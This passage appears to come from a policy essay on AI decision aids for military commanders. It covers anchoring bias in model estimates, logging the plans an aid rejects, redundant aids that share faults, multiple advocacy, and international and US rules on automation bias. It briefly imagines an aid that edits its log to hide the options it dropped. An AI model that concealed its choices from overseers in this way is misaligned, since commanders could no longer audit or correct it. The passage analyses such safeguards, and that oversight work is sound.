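Reruns can also show whether a number in the prompt pulls the aid's own estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives models anchors 1.5 times above and below the true figure and compares how far their estimates move when the anchor is informative and when it is irrelevant. A good aid should adjust its estimate for an informative anchor but not for an irrelevant one. As the title indicates, asking a model for several estimates does not reliably correct the bias.

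Logging has drawbacks too. A complete log would be valuable to an enemy, and officers may write less candidly if they expect investigators to read it. The log also has to be outside the aid's control, since an aid that could edit it could hide the options it dropped.

### Second systems and rival advisers

A second decision aid might catch what the first one misses. If each leaves out the best plan 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both leave it out only 1 percent of the time. But if they run on the same model and a shared fault hides the plan in 8 percent of all cases, both miss it about 8 percent of the time, and the second aid removes only a fifth of the risk. Aids from different companies can still share faults, because both may use the same underlying model or intelligence feed. Even with independent aids, someone has to compare two lists, which takes time.

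The political scientist Alexander George proposed a human version of this safeguard in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Under multiple advocacy, advisers with different views argue for their options in front of the president, who then chooses. George set three conditions. The advisers need roughly comparable influence, information, staff support and skill at bargaining. The president has to take part and keep the debate fair, and there must be enough time for it.

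One safeguard is to have a senior aide manage the debate by strengthening the weaker side, finding someone to argue for an unpopular option and arranging independent checks of the assumptions. In 2009 such a manager could have made sure that President Obama saw the 20,000-troop plan for Afghanistan that Admiral Mullen refused to provide. The role works best if the manager isn't promoting a policy, since an advocate who controls the debate can tilt it. A decision aid that compiles the options and also recommends one combines the roles of manager and advocate.

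A headquarters could assign a different officer to argue for each plan and let each run the software with different assumptions. This takes staff time, and the most persuasive officer may win with a worse plan. The safeguard also protects the commander less if all the officers let the same aid write their arguments.

### What official rules cover

Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts on military AI that address automation bias. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under its provision G, states should train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The second, a May 2025 provisional text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, includes a directive to "detect, correct or mitigate,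 as much as possible, automation bias".

Such training could help a commander question a plan on the screen. Neither provision covers how many plans an aid must show, how different they must be or whether it must disclose the ones it rejected. An army could therefore comply with both while its commanders still received lists that left out the best plan. The declaration also calls for methods and documentation that defence personnel can audit. That could justify logging rejected plans, though it does not specifically require it.

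The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out or prioritise targets for an operator, so the directive can apply to target ranking within a weapon system. It does not cover software that only drafts campaign plans, and it sets no standard for building a list of options.

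CSET's recommendations go further into daily practice, with limits on when commanders may use an aid, qualifications for operators, regular certification of units, an officer responsible for AI in each unit and records of incidents. These would help with many faults, but people can only record incidents they notice, and a plan missing from the options may leave no visible sign.

The existing rules on option sets are in ordinary planning doctrine, which armies wrote for human staffs. American and NATO procedures require plans to be feasible and clearly different from one another, and an army could apply the same tests to a decision aid's list. Showing commanders the rejected plans would need a new rule, because commanders do not receive those plans under NATO's procedure.
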